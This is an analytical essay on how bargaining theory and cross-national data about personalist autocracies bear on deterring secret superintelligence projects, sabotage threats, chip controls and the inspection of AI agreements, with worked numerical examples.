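He illustrates the point with two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31. More generally, suppose countries A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost them a and b respectively. A prefers peace if it gets more than p − a, and B prefers peace if A gets less than p + b. The gap between these limits is a + b, so there is a deal both prefer to war whenever war costs anything. This assumes that neither side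 likes gambling and that they can divide the prize.

Rational states can still end up fighting for three reasons. First, they may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If both people in the example feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. They could compare their estimates, but each would gain by exaggerating. Second, states may face a commitment problem, in which one side will later have an incentive to break a deal that suits both today. Fearon explains preventive war this way, because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. Third, the prize may be impossible to divide, though Fearon finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues.

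AI could make private information a more serious problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so both sides might expect to win a war. A secret cyberattack might also have left one side weaker than it knows. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts more weight on commitment problems and warns of a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. However, Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from attacks devised by a superintelligence.

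*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies the commitment problem from the American side, asking how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Models of signalling usually give each state a fixed "type", here its willingness to exploit a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest object that a state's type can change when new people take office or current leaders change their aims, so a signal that would be convincing if types were fixed may fail.

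In a personalist autocracy, the state's type is largely one man's aims. That might make it steadier while he rules, since no election will replace him, but it could change abruptly if he dies or comes to believe that dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it very hard for a state to threaten its rivals' survival even if it later wanted to. These look more useful than promises with a personalist ruler because they don't depend on him or his successor, but they are much harder to provide.

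Fearon mentions in a footnote, but does not pursue, the explanation that war may be rational for leaders who enjoy its benefits while the population suffers the harm. He considered this explanation very important in practice, and wrote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate name for his subject.

### A ruler who keeps the gains

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli 2007) models the case that Fearon set aside. It defines a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from war divided by his share of the costs. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as his country would. A ruler who captures a third of the gains and bears a tenth of the costs has a bias of about 3.3. Bias can also fall below 1, for instance if an elected leader expects to lose office after a defeat.

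In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. A country that attacks can expect to gain 20 and lose 30 (the cost of 10, plus half of 40), so an unbiased leader stays at peace. A leader with bias B weighs a gain of 20B against a loss of 30 and attacks if B is above 1.5, even though he knows the odds and has no taste for risk.

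If both leaders are unbiased, Jackson and Morelli prove that one can always pay the other enough to avoid war, provided the recipient keeps his word. Peace is still possible when only one leader is biased. In one example, a leader with a bias of 3 accepts a payment of 10 from an unbiased neighbour and stays at peace, but two leaders with a bias of 3 go to war whatever either offers. Citizens may therefore prefer a somewhat biased leader, because other countries will pay him to keep the peace. By the same logic, a ruler with personal reasons to race for superintelligence might still accept a pause, but he would probably demand more in return, which would give other rulers a reason to appear equally reckless.

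A transfer meant to preserve peace can lead to war if nobody can enforce the deal. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which a transfer of 8 preserves peace but a transfer of 10 leads to war, because the larger sum makes the recipient much more likely to win. Advanced chips would therefore be a particularly risky concession in an AI agreement, because they add directly to the capacity the agreement is meant to limit. Market access might be safer.

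A later extension of the model, *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, considers a leader who stays in power for a long time and finds that war sometimes starts only after a substantial delay. A few quiet years under an AI agreement would therefore be rather weak evidence that a ruler's interests matched his country's.

### Gambling for resurrection

A ruler can be biased without enjoying risk. Fearon doubted that many leaders enjoy it, because a leader who consistently preferred gambles would, like a compulsive gambler, keep accepting bets until he lost his state. He allowed that Hitler might be an exception. Theories of gambling for resurrection explain risky choices without assuming this unusual taste for risk.

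The best-known version, by George Downs and David Rocke, relies on hidden information. Citizens don't know everything their leader knows or how willing he is to take risks, and their attempts to hold leaders to account encourage some to gamble. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2009) shows that leaders may gamble even when nothing is hidden. In this model, the leader cares only about staying in office, which requires the support of more than half of a group of backers. Each backer is more likely to support him if an international dispute turns out well.

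Because the leader either keeps his office or loses it, his chance of survival follows an S-shaped curve, so he takes risks when he is likely to lose office and avoids them when he is likely to keep it. The curve is nearly flat when the outcome is terrible, steep around the point where he has half the support, and nearly flat again when he is safe. Suppose he has 200 backers, the outcome is scored from 0 to 1, and each backer's probability of supporting him equals the score. By the model's formula, a certain outcome of 0.45 gives him about a 24 per cent chance of survival. A coin toss between 0.35 and 0.55 has the same average but gives him about 39 per cent, so he gambles. If he can have 0.55 for certain, his chance is 76 per cent, and he declines a coin toss between 0.45 and 0.65 because it would reduce his chance to 61 per cent.

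Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany in the First World War. They argue that by the end of 1916 its political leaders were so desperate for an adequate peace that they launched unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Fearon's doubt about risk-seeking leaders holds only in part, because it concerned leaders who prefer gambles in all circumstances.

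The model requires backers who can remove the leader, so it fits some personalist rulers better than others. A ruler in full control of his army and party has little reason to risk his position. Political bias is probably greatest when nobody can punish the ruler, whereas gambling for resurrection begins when somebody might. A failed coup or a disastrous war could quickly move him from the first condition to the second, and foreign governments might not notice. It is unclear how often insecure leaders gamble. *Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans 2003) examined leaders from 1919 to 1992 and concluded, as its title suggests, that insecure leaders are less likely to start international conflicts.

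### One secret project and four decision-makers

An example with invented numbers shows how these problems affect deterrence by sabotage. A government is considering a secret superintelligence project while its rivals threaten sabotage, as in the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The project succeeds despite sabotage with probability p. Success is worth 100, failure is worth −60 and not starting is worth 0.

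With p = 0.3, a state that bears the whole cost expects to gain 0.3 × 100 = 30 and lose 0.7 × 60 = 42. It doesn't start. Three kinds of ruler would start:

- A ruler who gets the full benefit but bears half the cost compares 30 with 21. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, his bias is 2.
- A ruler whose officials tell him that p is 0.5 compares 50 with 30, even if he bears the full cost.
- A ruler who expects to lose power, and whose present position is already worth −50, compares that with the project's expected value of 30 − 42 = −12. The project is a bad bet, but it is better than what he has.

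The decision-maker breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss. If the decision-maker loses c when the project fails, then 100p = c(1 − p), so p = c ÷ (100 + c). The country bears the full loss of 60, so its break-even point is 60 ÷ 160 = 0.375. The ruler bears half the loss, so his is 30 ÷ 130, or about 0.23. If p lies between 0.23 and 0.375, the country would be better off without the project, but the ruler would start it anyway. Rivals who had used sabotage to reduce p to 0.3 might think they had done enough to deter the project, but the ruler would still go ahead.

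They could go further and reduce p to 0.1, or find a way to make the ruler himself lose 100 if the project fails. The table gives the project's expected value in each case. The decision-maker compares this value with 0, except in the last row, where the ruler compares it with −50.

| Who decides | p = 0.3, failure costs 60 in all | Sabotage cuts p to 0.1 | Failure costs the decision-maker 100 | Break-even p at the original cost |
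|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bearing the full cost | −12: stops | −44: stops | −40: stops | 0.375 |
| Ruler bearing half the cost | +9: starts | −17: stops | −40: stops | 0.23 |
| Ruler told that p is 0.5 | +20: starts | +20: starts, unless he hears of the change | 0: indifferent | 0.375 |
| Ruler whose position is worth −50 | −12: starts | −44: starts | −40: starts | 0.06 |

More effective sabotage or a personal cost of 100 would restore deterrence for the ruler who escapes half the cost. For a misinformed ruler, more effective sabotage changes nothing unless somebody tells him about it, and a personal cost of 100 only makes him indifferent between stopping and continuing. Correct information would work better, since he would stop at the original cost if he knew the true odds.

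Neither remedy alone deters the ruler who expects to lose power. To deter him with only one, rivals would have to get p below about 0.06 or raise the penalty for failure above about 114. They could instead combine the two, which would reduce the project's value to −80, or improve his alternative, perhaps with a credible offer of personal safety. The offer would only have to make his present position worth more than −12, which might well demand less of them than the threats.

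This last case assumes that −60 is the ruler's whole position after failure. If the 60 were instead a loss on top of his existing troubles, and success added 100 to his position of −50, starting the project would leave him at −62 on average, so he would stop. Gambling for resurrection makes sense mainly when failure replaces a disaster that the ruler already expects.

A ruler who is both biased and misinformed is harder to stop. Suppose he bears half the cost and his officials overstate p by 0.2. If sabotage reduces p to 0.1, he hears 0.3 and starts, because he expects to gain 30 and lose 21. The same sabotage would have stopped him if he had been only biased or only misinformed.

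### Can rivals make the threats work?

Reducing p to 0.1 may be difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If projects also resisted cyberattacks, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. An autocracy that already watches its scientists closely might reach that point early.

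A personal threat to the ruler has to depend on what he does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with an AI race to make a closely related point. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

threshold = [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π,

where I is the cost of acting, π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation. With I = 10 and π = 0.5, doubling D from 100 to 200 raises the threshold from 120 to 220, so a more terrible war is easier to deter. In the paper's AI race, a player who waits does nothing to reduce the chance of global catastrophe. D drops out of the calculation, and even a perfectly rational player isn't deterred by a worse disaster.

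The same logic applies to threats against a ruler. If he believes that foreign governments will try to overthrow him whether or not he builds superintelligence, their threat gives him no reason to stop. It also lowers the value of his present position, and could leave a secure ruler with little to lose. A government that threatens him personally would need to convince him that it will leave him alone if he complies, which is hard to do after threatening him.

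### Would the ruler rather nobody raced?

Some researchers think the race is less attractive than it looks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it is a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts the argument in the text.)

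If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). It should hold back if q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still work.

These models assume that states are informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. A ruler might value winning alone more highly than the state would, because it would secure his position at home. If he valued it at 8 instead of 2, he would need to be at least one third confident that the other side was holding back before he would do the same. At 12 he would race whatever he believed about the other side, so verification could not persuade him to stop.

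Katzke and Futerman also warn that even a controllable superintelligence would concentrate power in the hands of those who ran it and make a successful coup far more likely. They have American democracy in mind, but a personalist ruler has reason to worry too. Unless he can operate the system himself, he must trust engineers and security officers with something more powerful than his army. A ruler who splits his military commands to prevent a coup might decide, out of self-interest, that superintelligence is too dangerous to let his subordinates build. He might instead give the project to relatives and accept the remaining risk.

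### Monitoring that exposes a ruler

Verification can weaken the security of the state being inspected. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state that might arm in secret and another that might respond with sanctions, an arms race, an attack or covert support for a coup. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating. But inspectors who learn whether a base holds forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. If they learn too much, their government may prefer to exploit that advantage rather than keep the agreement.

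Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Suppose monitoring must catch at least 60 per cent of cheating to deter it, but monitoring that catches more than 50 per cent reveals enough to invite an attack. Then no level of monitoring is acceptable to both sides, even though both would be better off with a deal. If monitoring revealed only whether a side was complying, their model predicts that the two sides could always reach a deal.

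Better-designed inspections can ease the problem. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access. At one Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the details of other missiles. Daley describes a possible AI equivalent, chips that use cryptography to prove how they have been used without disclosing the training process. But he expects better AI analysis to extract more secrets from the information inspectors receive.

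*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. As Katzke and Futerman summarise its theory, agreements are easiest when outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't deeply integrated into the economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on it. They suggest keeping its chips separate from those that run military AI.

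A personalist autocracy might also need to keep AI training separate from internal security. If the same data centres ran the software that tracked dissidents or monitored the ruler's bodyguards, an inspection of AI training could expose the system that kept him in power. Coe and Vaynman note that monitoring is riskier at sites involved in a regime's internal security.

A ruler who fears his own officers will also accept less monitoring. Suppose he values an agreement at 10 and staying in power at 200. He would reject any inspection that raised his chance of being overthrown by more than five percentage points, even if it posed no military danger to his country. Since most ousted personalist rulers end up in exile, in prison or dead, he could value staying in power much more than this and tolerate even less risk.

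Even if his foreign rival acts in good faith, inspections could make a ruler more afraid of his domestic enemies. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger comes from what the monitoring state might do with the information, but disloyal officers could use that information without any foreign government's help. Inspections might also require separate branches of the security services to share records and meet the same foreigners, which coup-proofing often tries to prevent. These domestic risks could remain even if an honest international inspectorate reassured the ruler about foreign threats.

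A ruler who suspects that his officials are deceiving him might find inspectors useful. Coe and Vaynman report that in the mid-1980s Soviet leaders came to see their military's objections to inspections as an attempt to hide waste and incompetence, and that this helped make the missile treaty possible. The Soviet Union wasn't a personalist autocracy by then, but a ruler who dominates his generals should find it easier to overrule them. Vaynman also argues that uncertainty caused by a leadership transition or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

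### How much does evasion prove?

If rulers have private reasons to obstruct inspectors, obstruction is weaker evidence of cheating. The best-known case is Saddam Hussein's evasion of weapons inspectors. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the effect could be.

Suppose an inspector begins with even odds that a state is cheating on an AI agreement. From experience with other governments, she expects 90 per cent of cheaters and 10 per cent of compliant states to evade inspection. If this state evades, the probability that it is cheating is

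0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If 70 per cent of compliant personalist rulers also evade because they fear a coup, the 0.1 becomes 0.7 and the probability of cheating falls to 0.45 ÷ 0.8, or about 56 per cent, which is barely above the original even odds. A rival that sabotaged every such ruler who evaded would attack a compliant state about 44 per cent of the time. Repeated evasion might add little evidence, because a ruler who fears inspectors in March probably still fears them in June.

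This also weakens the incentive to comply. If rivals punish all evasion, cheating raises the chance of punishment from 10 to 90 per cent in the first case, but only from 70 to 90 per cent in the second. With a penalty of 60, cheating adds 48 to the expected penalty in the first case and 12 in the second. Coe and Vaynman mention in a note that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because rivals may punish a state even if it complies.

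Inspectors could focus on places where a compliant ruler has little to hide. They learn little from being refused access to a palace if even a compliant ruler would refuse. A refusal at a remote data centre unconnected to his security is more suspicious, and might come closer to the 90 per cent case. But the ruler would first have to agree to keep data centres away from sites tied to his security, and a cheater would have good reason to put his illegal chips near the palace.

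### What the models leave open

All these results depend on numbers the modeller chose. Nobody has measured what superintelligence would be worth to a particular ruler or how much of a foreign penalty would reach him. Rivals would also struggle to infer these numbers from his behaviour, and a threat that might stop a biased ruler could make a desperate one more dangerous.

Models are also poor at predicting individual cases. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Even a ruler whose bias was well above the threshold might never start a project, for reasons no simple model includes.

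The most important missing number is the share of compliant rulers who fear a coup in this way. In the inspection example, evasion implies a 90 per cent chance of cheating if none of them do, about 85 per cent if a tenth do, and about 69 per cent if half do. An inspector who thought a 75 per cent chance was enough to justify sabotage would act if the share were a tenth but not if it were half. The algebra is valid for either share, so she would have to get the actual one from the historical record.

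## What cross-national data show about personalist regimes

For most of the world's states since the Second World War, political scientists have counted how often different kinds of regime start disputes, meet resistance when they threaten other states, and try to build nuclear weapons. These data don't cover how regimes behave over AI, and political scientists don't seem to have counted how many compliant rulers evade inspectors because they fear a coup.

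### Which dictatorships start disputes

Most research on conflict uses the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, a list of occasions since 1816 on which one state threatened or used military force against another. Researchers usually arrange the data in ordered pairs of countries, so Egypt's behaviour towards Israel in 1970 and Israel's behaviour towards Egypt that year are separate observations. This lets them distinguish the state that starts a dispute from its target, and account for differences in power, distance and alliances.

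Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, report that earlier work using Geddes's regime types found that single-party regimes tended to be somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships, and personalist regimes more prone to conflict. Jessica Weeks then separated two questions that Geddes's types combine: whether insiders can restrain the leader, and whether the regime is civilian or military. The textbook chapter *Checks and Balances* sets out the four resulting types. Civilian insiders can restrain the leader of a "machine", and military officers can restrain the leader of a "junta". A "boss" is a civilian ruler with power concentrated in his own hands, and a "strongman" is his military equivalent.

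Weeks expected machines, the civilian regimes with powerful insiders, to be the most peaceful of the four types, because civilian officials tend to be more sceptical of military force than officers. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, she found that machines are no more belligerent overall than democracies. Much of the aggression that scholars had attributed to dictatorship in general therefore seems to come from particular kinds. If the specialists who now call Xi a personalist ruler are right, China has been moving from a machine towards a boss regime, although the same party is formally in charge.

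Her two explanations for personalist aggression, weak restraint and the selection of leaders more willing to use force, don't apply equally well to today's rulers. Many personalist leaders took power through a revolution, civil war or violent coup, which gave them reason to think that force works. Xi rose through a party, Boris Yeltsin picked Putin as his successor, and Kim Jong Un inherited his position. Weak restraint may apply to all three, but the historical averages include many rulers who took power more violently.

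The average effect may also be fairly small. *War is Bad Advice* (Radtke 2014) presents preliminary results from doctoral research using more than 600,000 yearly observations of country pairs. A country at the top of Weeks's personalism scale had about 15 per cent higher odds of starting a dispute than a country at the bottom, after accounting for distance, alliances and years of peace. That difference would be useful for comparing many countries over decades, but it would be little help in predicting whether one ruler will start a dispute next year.

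Having the option of a powerful weapon may widen the gap. Some states can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium but have not built a bomb, which is known as nuclear latency. Between 1945 and 2000, a typical state without this capacity had about a 15 in 100,000 chance of starting a dispute with a given country in a given year, compared with about 21 in 100,000 for a state with it. For a state with 150 possible opponents, that is roughly one dispute every 44 years without the capacity and one every 32 years with it.

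Latency seems to matter mainly under personal rule. Its effect is statistically significant only for regimes that score above about 0.66 on a personalism scale from 0 to 1, and then only at the lenient 10 per cent level. A plausible explanation is that latency encourages rulers to take more risks abroad, and that a personalist ruler has no colleagues who can safely tell him he is overrating it. Personalist regimes were also more likely to have the capacity, with a predicted probability of 9.9 per cent in a given year, compared with 5.3 per cent for other regimes.

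A country that paused AI development would be in a somewhat similar position, because it would keep its chips and engineers and could restart quickly. A pause might then embolden a personalist ruler more than a party leadership. The comparison is loose, though, because latency can deter an attacker who fears that the victim will respond by building a bomb, and it isn't obvious that idle data centres would deter anyone.

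### Cronies and frightened ministers

Radtke also looked for evidence of the dictator's dilemma among rulers' ministers. His theory begins with a choice of minister. A competent minister makes the ruler's power more valuable but has a better chance of overthrowing him. If s is the share of power that the ruler keeps, Δ is the difference that competence makes and θ is a competent minister's chance of removing him, the ruler's payoffs are

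competent minister: s(1 + Δ) − θ ÷ (1 − s)

crony: s(1 − Δ)

as long as nobody actually attempts a coup. The last term in the first line represents the ruler's fear, which grows as he leaves less power for everyone else. Take Δ = 0.2 and θ = 0.05. A ruler with 60 per cent of the power gets about 0.60 from a competent minister and 0.48 from a crony, so he chooses competence. A ruler with 90 per cent gets 0.58 from a competent minister and 0.72 from a crony. He does better by accepting bad advice in exchange for safety, which is rational but leaves him less able to judge anything else.

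To test this, Radtke collected data on 2,052 defence ministers who served between 1945 and 2000. He looked for signs of cronyism, such as an old friendship with the leader, unusually fast promotion or a lack of relevant experience. Gamal Abdel Nasser's defence minister in Egypt, Abdel Hakim Amer, was a close friend who rose four military ranks as soon as Nasser took power, and Radtke describes him as grossly incompetent. By contrast, Khrushchev's defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, was highly capable and did much to modernise the Soviet army. Among dictatorships, the odds that the minister was a crony were about 2.4 times as high at the top of the personalism scale as at the bottom, and the odds that he ended up in prison or dead were about 1.6 times as high.

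Having a crony as defence minister was associated with about 19 per cent higher odds that a country would start a dispute, and a purge with about 13 per cent higher odds. When Radtke included both cronyism and purges in his model, the separate effect of personalism almost vanished.

Personalism may still be harmful, for a reason Way and Weeks explain with an example from labour economics. If education helps people into better jobs, a study that compares only people in the same job will miss much of what education does for their earnings. In the same way, if personalist rulers start disputes because they appoint cronies, comparing rulers with equally bad ministers hides the effect of personalism. Radtke's result fits that account, but the personalism scale he uses includes whether high office depends on the leader's favour, so it partly measures cronyism itself.

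The association with cronies and purges was strongest when the country was much weaker than its opponent, and unclear when it was much stronger. This makes sense, since overconfidence is most likely to change the decision of a state that ought to back down. If the same is true of AI, bad advice would be more dangerous in Russia, or in a China that had fallen well behind, than in a country that was already winning. But a ruler's view of AI might depend more on company executives, scientists or intelligence officers than on defence ministers, and nobody appears to have collected similar data on those other advisers.

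### Threats that targets resist

If audience costs, the punishment a leader would face for backing down, make his threats more credible, they could come from a politburo or a junta as well as from voters. This requires that its members can organise against the leader without his finding out, and that foreigners can see that they can. Khrushchev's rivals secured the cooperation of the KGB, the Soviet security service, before they moved against him. A ruler who controls the security service himself can usually stop such a plot early.

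It is hard to observe whether foreigners believe a threat, so researchers look at whether the target of a threat or attack responds with military action. A credible threat should meet less resistance. Across 1,582 disputes between 1946 and 1999, the estimated probability of resistance varied considerably with the type of regime that started the dispute, even after controlling for factors such as relative power, distance, alliances and the issue at stake.

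| Regime that started the dispute | Estimated probability that the target resisted |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Monarchy in which the ruling family shares power | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | about 44% |
| Personalist regime | about 48% |

Personalist regimes met resistance about 1.8 times as often as democracies or single-party regimes. Military regimes fell in between, but their difference from democracies was not statistically significant. Monarchs who ruled without their relatives also seemed to meet more resistance, but that result was not statistically significant either. In the Gulf states, the credibility of a ruler's threats may therefore depend on whether his family can still stop him.

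Relative military power did not predict resistance in these disputes, which counts against the alternative explanation that coup-proofing weakens personalist rulers' armies and so gives their targets less to fear. The higher rate of resistance also held when several of the most conflict-prone countries were removed. A more serious doubt concerns the usual explanation for that rate, which is probably less reliable than the finding itself. Radtke notes that researchers have found little sign of audience costs in historical crises, and that Downs and Sechser (2012) did not find the expected results when they tested the mechanism directly. The disputes also include uses of force, not only explicit threats, and a government that fires back at an attacker hasn't necessarily disbelieved a threat.

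### Attempts to build nuclear weapons

Nuclear programmes are the closest historical parallel to a secret bid for superintelligence, since both are expensive, technically difficult and alarming to rivals. Way and Weeks argue that, by comparing democracies with all dictatorships at once, earlier researchers wrongly concluded that regime type made little difference to whether a state sought nuclear weapons.

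Way and Weeks compared personalist regimes with all other regimes from 1946 to 2009, using two lists of nuclear programmes. In their 2012 draft, personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of their years in power on the first list, compared with 2.1 per cent for other regimes. On the second list, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 per cent. In the article they published in 2014, they still concluded that personalist regimes were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

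Earlier studies could have missed this by averaging personalist regimes with other dictatorships. Way and Weeks found no clear difference between democracies and the other dictatorships, so this example assumes that both pursue nuclear weapons in 2.1 per cent of years, compared with 7 per cent for personalist regimes. If personalist regimes account for 30 per cent of all the years that countries spend under dictatorship, the average for all dictatorships is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 2.1, or about 3.6 per cent. The gap with democracies is then 1.5 percentage points for dictatorships as a whole, compared with 4.9 for personalist regimes alone, and the smaller gap is much harder to detect in a small number of cases.

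The raw percentages could mislead if personalist rulers governed countries with more enemies or larger economies. Way and Weeks therefore controlled for the number of neighbouring countries, material capabilities and income. Among countries with economies large enough to support a programme, the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were about five times as high for personalist regimes on the first list and six times as high on the second. The association also appeared when they counted governments that had only explored the idea, as Switzerland did for many years.

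Another difficulty is that slow programmes count for more. A government that spends 30 years failing to build a bomb adds 30 years to the total, while one that succeeds in five years adds only five. Way and Weeks dealt with this by looking only at when programmes began. Depending on the model, personalist regimes were between 2.4 and 3.2 times as likely as others to start one in a given year. This evidence is weaker, because only four of the eight estimates are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but it suggests that slow progress isn't the whole explanation.

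Way and Weeks think personalist rulers want nuclear weapons partly to protect themselves. A strong conventional army would also deter foreign intervention, but its generals might overthrow the ruler. A nuclear programme gives him military power that is in the hands of scientists, who are less able to stage a coup. Superintelligence might appeal to a ruler for similar reasons, if he could trust the people running it.

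Even if the finding carries over to advanced AI, personalist rule may have less effect on which states pursue it. Very few states have tried to build nuclear weapons, whereas AI has commercial uses that attract almost every rich country. Raising the odds fivefold increases a 2 per cent chance of pursuit to about 9 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance to about 95 per cent. In a major power with a large technology industry, personalist rule probably has less effect on whether the state develops advanced AI than on how its ruler responds when others ask him to stop.

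### Small numbers, disputed dates and dangerous neighbours

The nuclear findings rest on very few cases. Way and Weeks had only 17 programme starts on the first list and 15 on the second, so the classification of one ruler can matter a great deal. If, purely as an illustration, personalist regimes accounted for 15 per cent of all country-years and five of the 17 starts, they would be about 2.4 times as likely as other regimes to start a programme. Moving a single start to the other group would reduce this to about 1.7. China's programme, which began in the mid-1950s, could be moved this way, because Way and Weeks count Mao as personalist and Geddes's own typology does not.

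Researchers also disagree about what counts as a programme. The first list has Libya pursuing nuclear weapons for 34 years, from 1970 to 2003, and the second doesn't include Libya. Iraq's programme runs for 14 years on the first list and 30 on the second. The main result holds on both lists, and also when Way and Weeks leave out Libya, Iraq, Iran or North Korea one at a time. But this doesn't show whether the result would hold without two or three of them.

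An attempt to build superintelligence would probably be even harder to date than a nuclear programme. A nuclear programme needs fissile material and usually an official decision, while an AI company may approach superintelligence through a series of ordinary commercial products.

Another possibility is that external threats cause both the regime and the conflict. Countries whose neighbours threaten their territory are more likely to come under military rule and to stay under it, and they would have more reasons to fight under any government. Military dictatorships, including those that one officer dominates, start more disputes than civilian party regimes, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for territorial rivalries. This weakens the case that regime type makes Weeks's strongmen start more conflicts. It weakens the same case about bosses less, because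 threats don't seem to produce civilian personalist rule in the same way.

Way and Weeks try to rule out this sort of explanation in two ways. They use the number of land neighbours as a measure of danger, since a ruler can't easily change his country's location. They also compare each country with itself over time, and personalist rule still predicts the pursuit of nuclear weapons. This comparison rules out permanent differences such as geography, but not a crisis that both brings a ruler to power and gives him a reason to want the bomb.

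Individual rulers also differ a lot. In Park's 2023 policy brief, *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, certain personal backgrounds help explain decisions about pursuing nuclear weapons. A statistical model in a 2015 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk put Ukraine's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in 1994 at about 9 per cent under Leonid Kuchma, who had never been a rebel, and at 38 per cent under a former rebel, with everything else the same. Former rebels seem to value national independence highly and to trust allies less.

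This complicates the comparison between regimes, because some of the best-known personalist rulers had been rebels. Xi, unlike Mao, did not lead a revolution, so part of the danger associated with rulers like Mao may not apply to him. Even personalist regimes in general pursued nuclear weapons in only 7 per cent of their years in power.

Results for one weapon may not hold for another. Leaders who had studied in Western nuclear powers were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to pursue chemical or biological ones. Regime type may likewise affect AI differently from nuclear weapons.

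Finally, the samples miss most of the rulers who matter for AI. The data on resistance to threats end in 1999, the year Putin became prime minister, and classify post-Soviet Russia as mixed rather than personalist. The nuclear data end in 2009, before Xi or Kim Jong Un took power.

### Threats, chip denial and treaties

For MAIM, the dispute data above are more informative about the threats a personalist ruler makes than about those he receives. If other governments resist his threats more often, he may need to carry out some sabotage to show that he is serious, which is riskier than issuing a warning. The data leave open whether he would give in to a foreign threat. Way and Weeks do warn against threatening to overthrow a ruler, arguing that foreign attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi gave other rulers more reason to want nuclear weapons. Threatening to remove a ruler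 who builds superintelligence could likewise make him want it more.

Economic pressure looks more promising, though the evidence for it may suffer from selection bias. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright (2010) find that sanctions destabilise personalist rulers most, and suggest that these rulers find it hard to replace lost foreign income or to make up for it with more repression. Way and Weeks point out that other dictators may adopt policies that provoke sanctions only when they have strong support at home, so the ones who face sanctions would be unusually secure.

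Suppose, for example, that under sanctions a secure ruler has a 10 per cent chance of losing office and an insecure one 30 per cent, whatever the type of regime. If only secure party leaders risk sanctions, 10 per cent of those sanctioned would lose office. If secure and insecure personalist rulers risk sanctions in equal numbers, 20 per cent of those sanctioned would. Sanctions would then appear twice as dangerous to personalist rulers, even though a party leader and a personalist ruler who were equally secure would face the same risk.

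The case for chip controls doesn't depend much on how this dispute turns out, because their main purpose is to deny a capability. Losing access to chips doesn't directly stop a ruler from paying his supporters. If the controls did make him insecure, that might be a disadvantage, because an insecure ruler may gamble. The controls could also be rather weak as economic pressure. Way and Weeks cite an estimate that North Korea was spending $700 million a year on nuclear weapons alone, nearly 2 per cent of its economy. The average country spent about that share on its entire military.

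Slowing a personalist state down may not be enough to make it fail. On Way and Weeks's first list, North Korea took 26 years to get from the start of its programme to a nuclear weapon. But the Soviet Union took four years under Stalin and China took nine under Mao, while democratic India took 24. Other researchers have associated slow programmes with the lack of a functioning bureaucracy, not with personalist rule as such. China's AI industry is far closer to Stalin's nuclear programme than to Gaddafi's, at least in technical ability. However, Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, and the Soviet Union assisted China until about 1960, so the speed of these two programmes is also an argument for keeping chips and technical secrets away from a capable rival.

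There is less evidence on treaties. Way and Weeks cite work by Steven Miller and Scott Sagan on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Democratic members were more likely than others to keep their commitment, and this difference between regimes appeared only after joining. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued nuclear weapons while they were members. A personalist ruler's signature is thus weaker evidence of restraint than a democracy's. The comparison has its own selection problem, however, because governments choose whether to join, and a democracy with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up little by signing.

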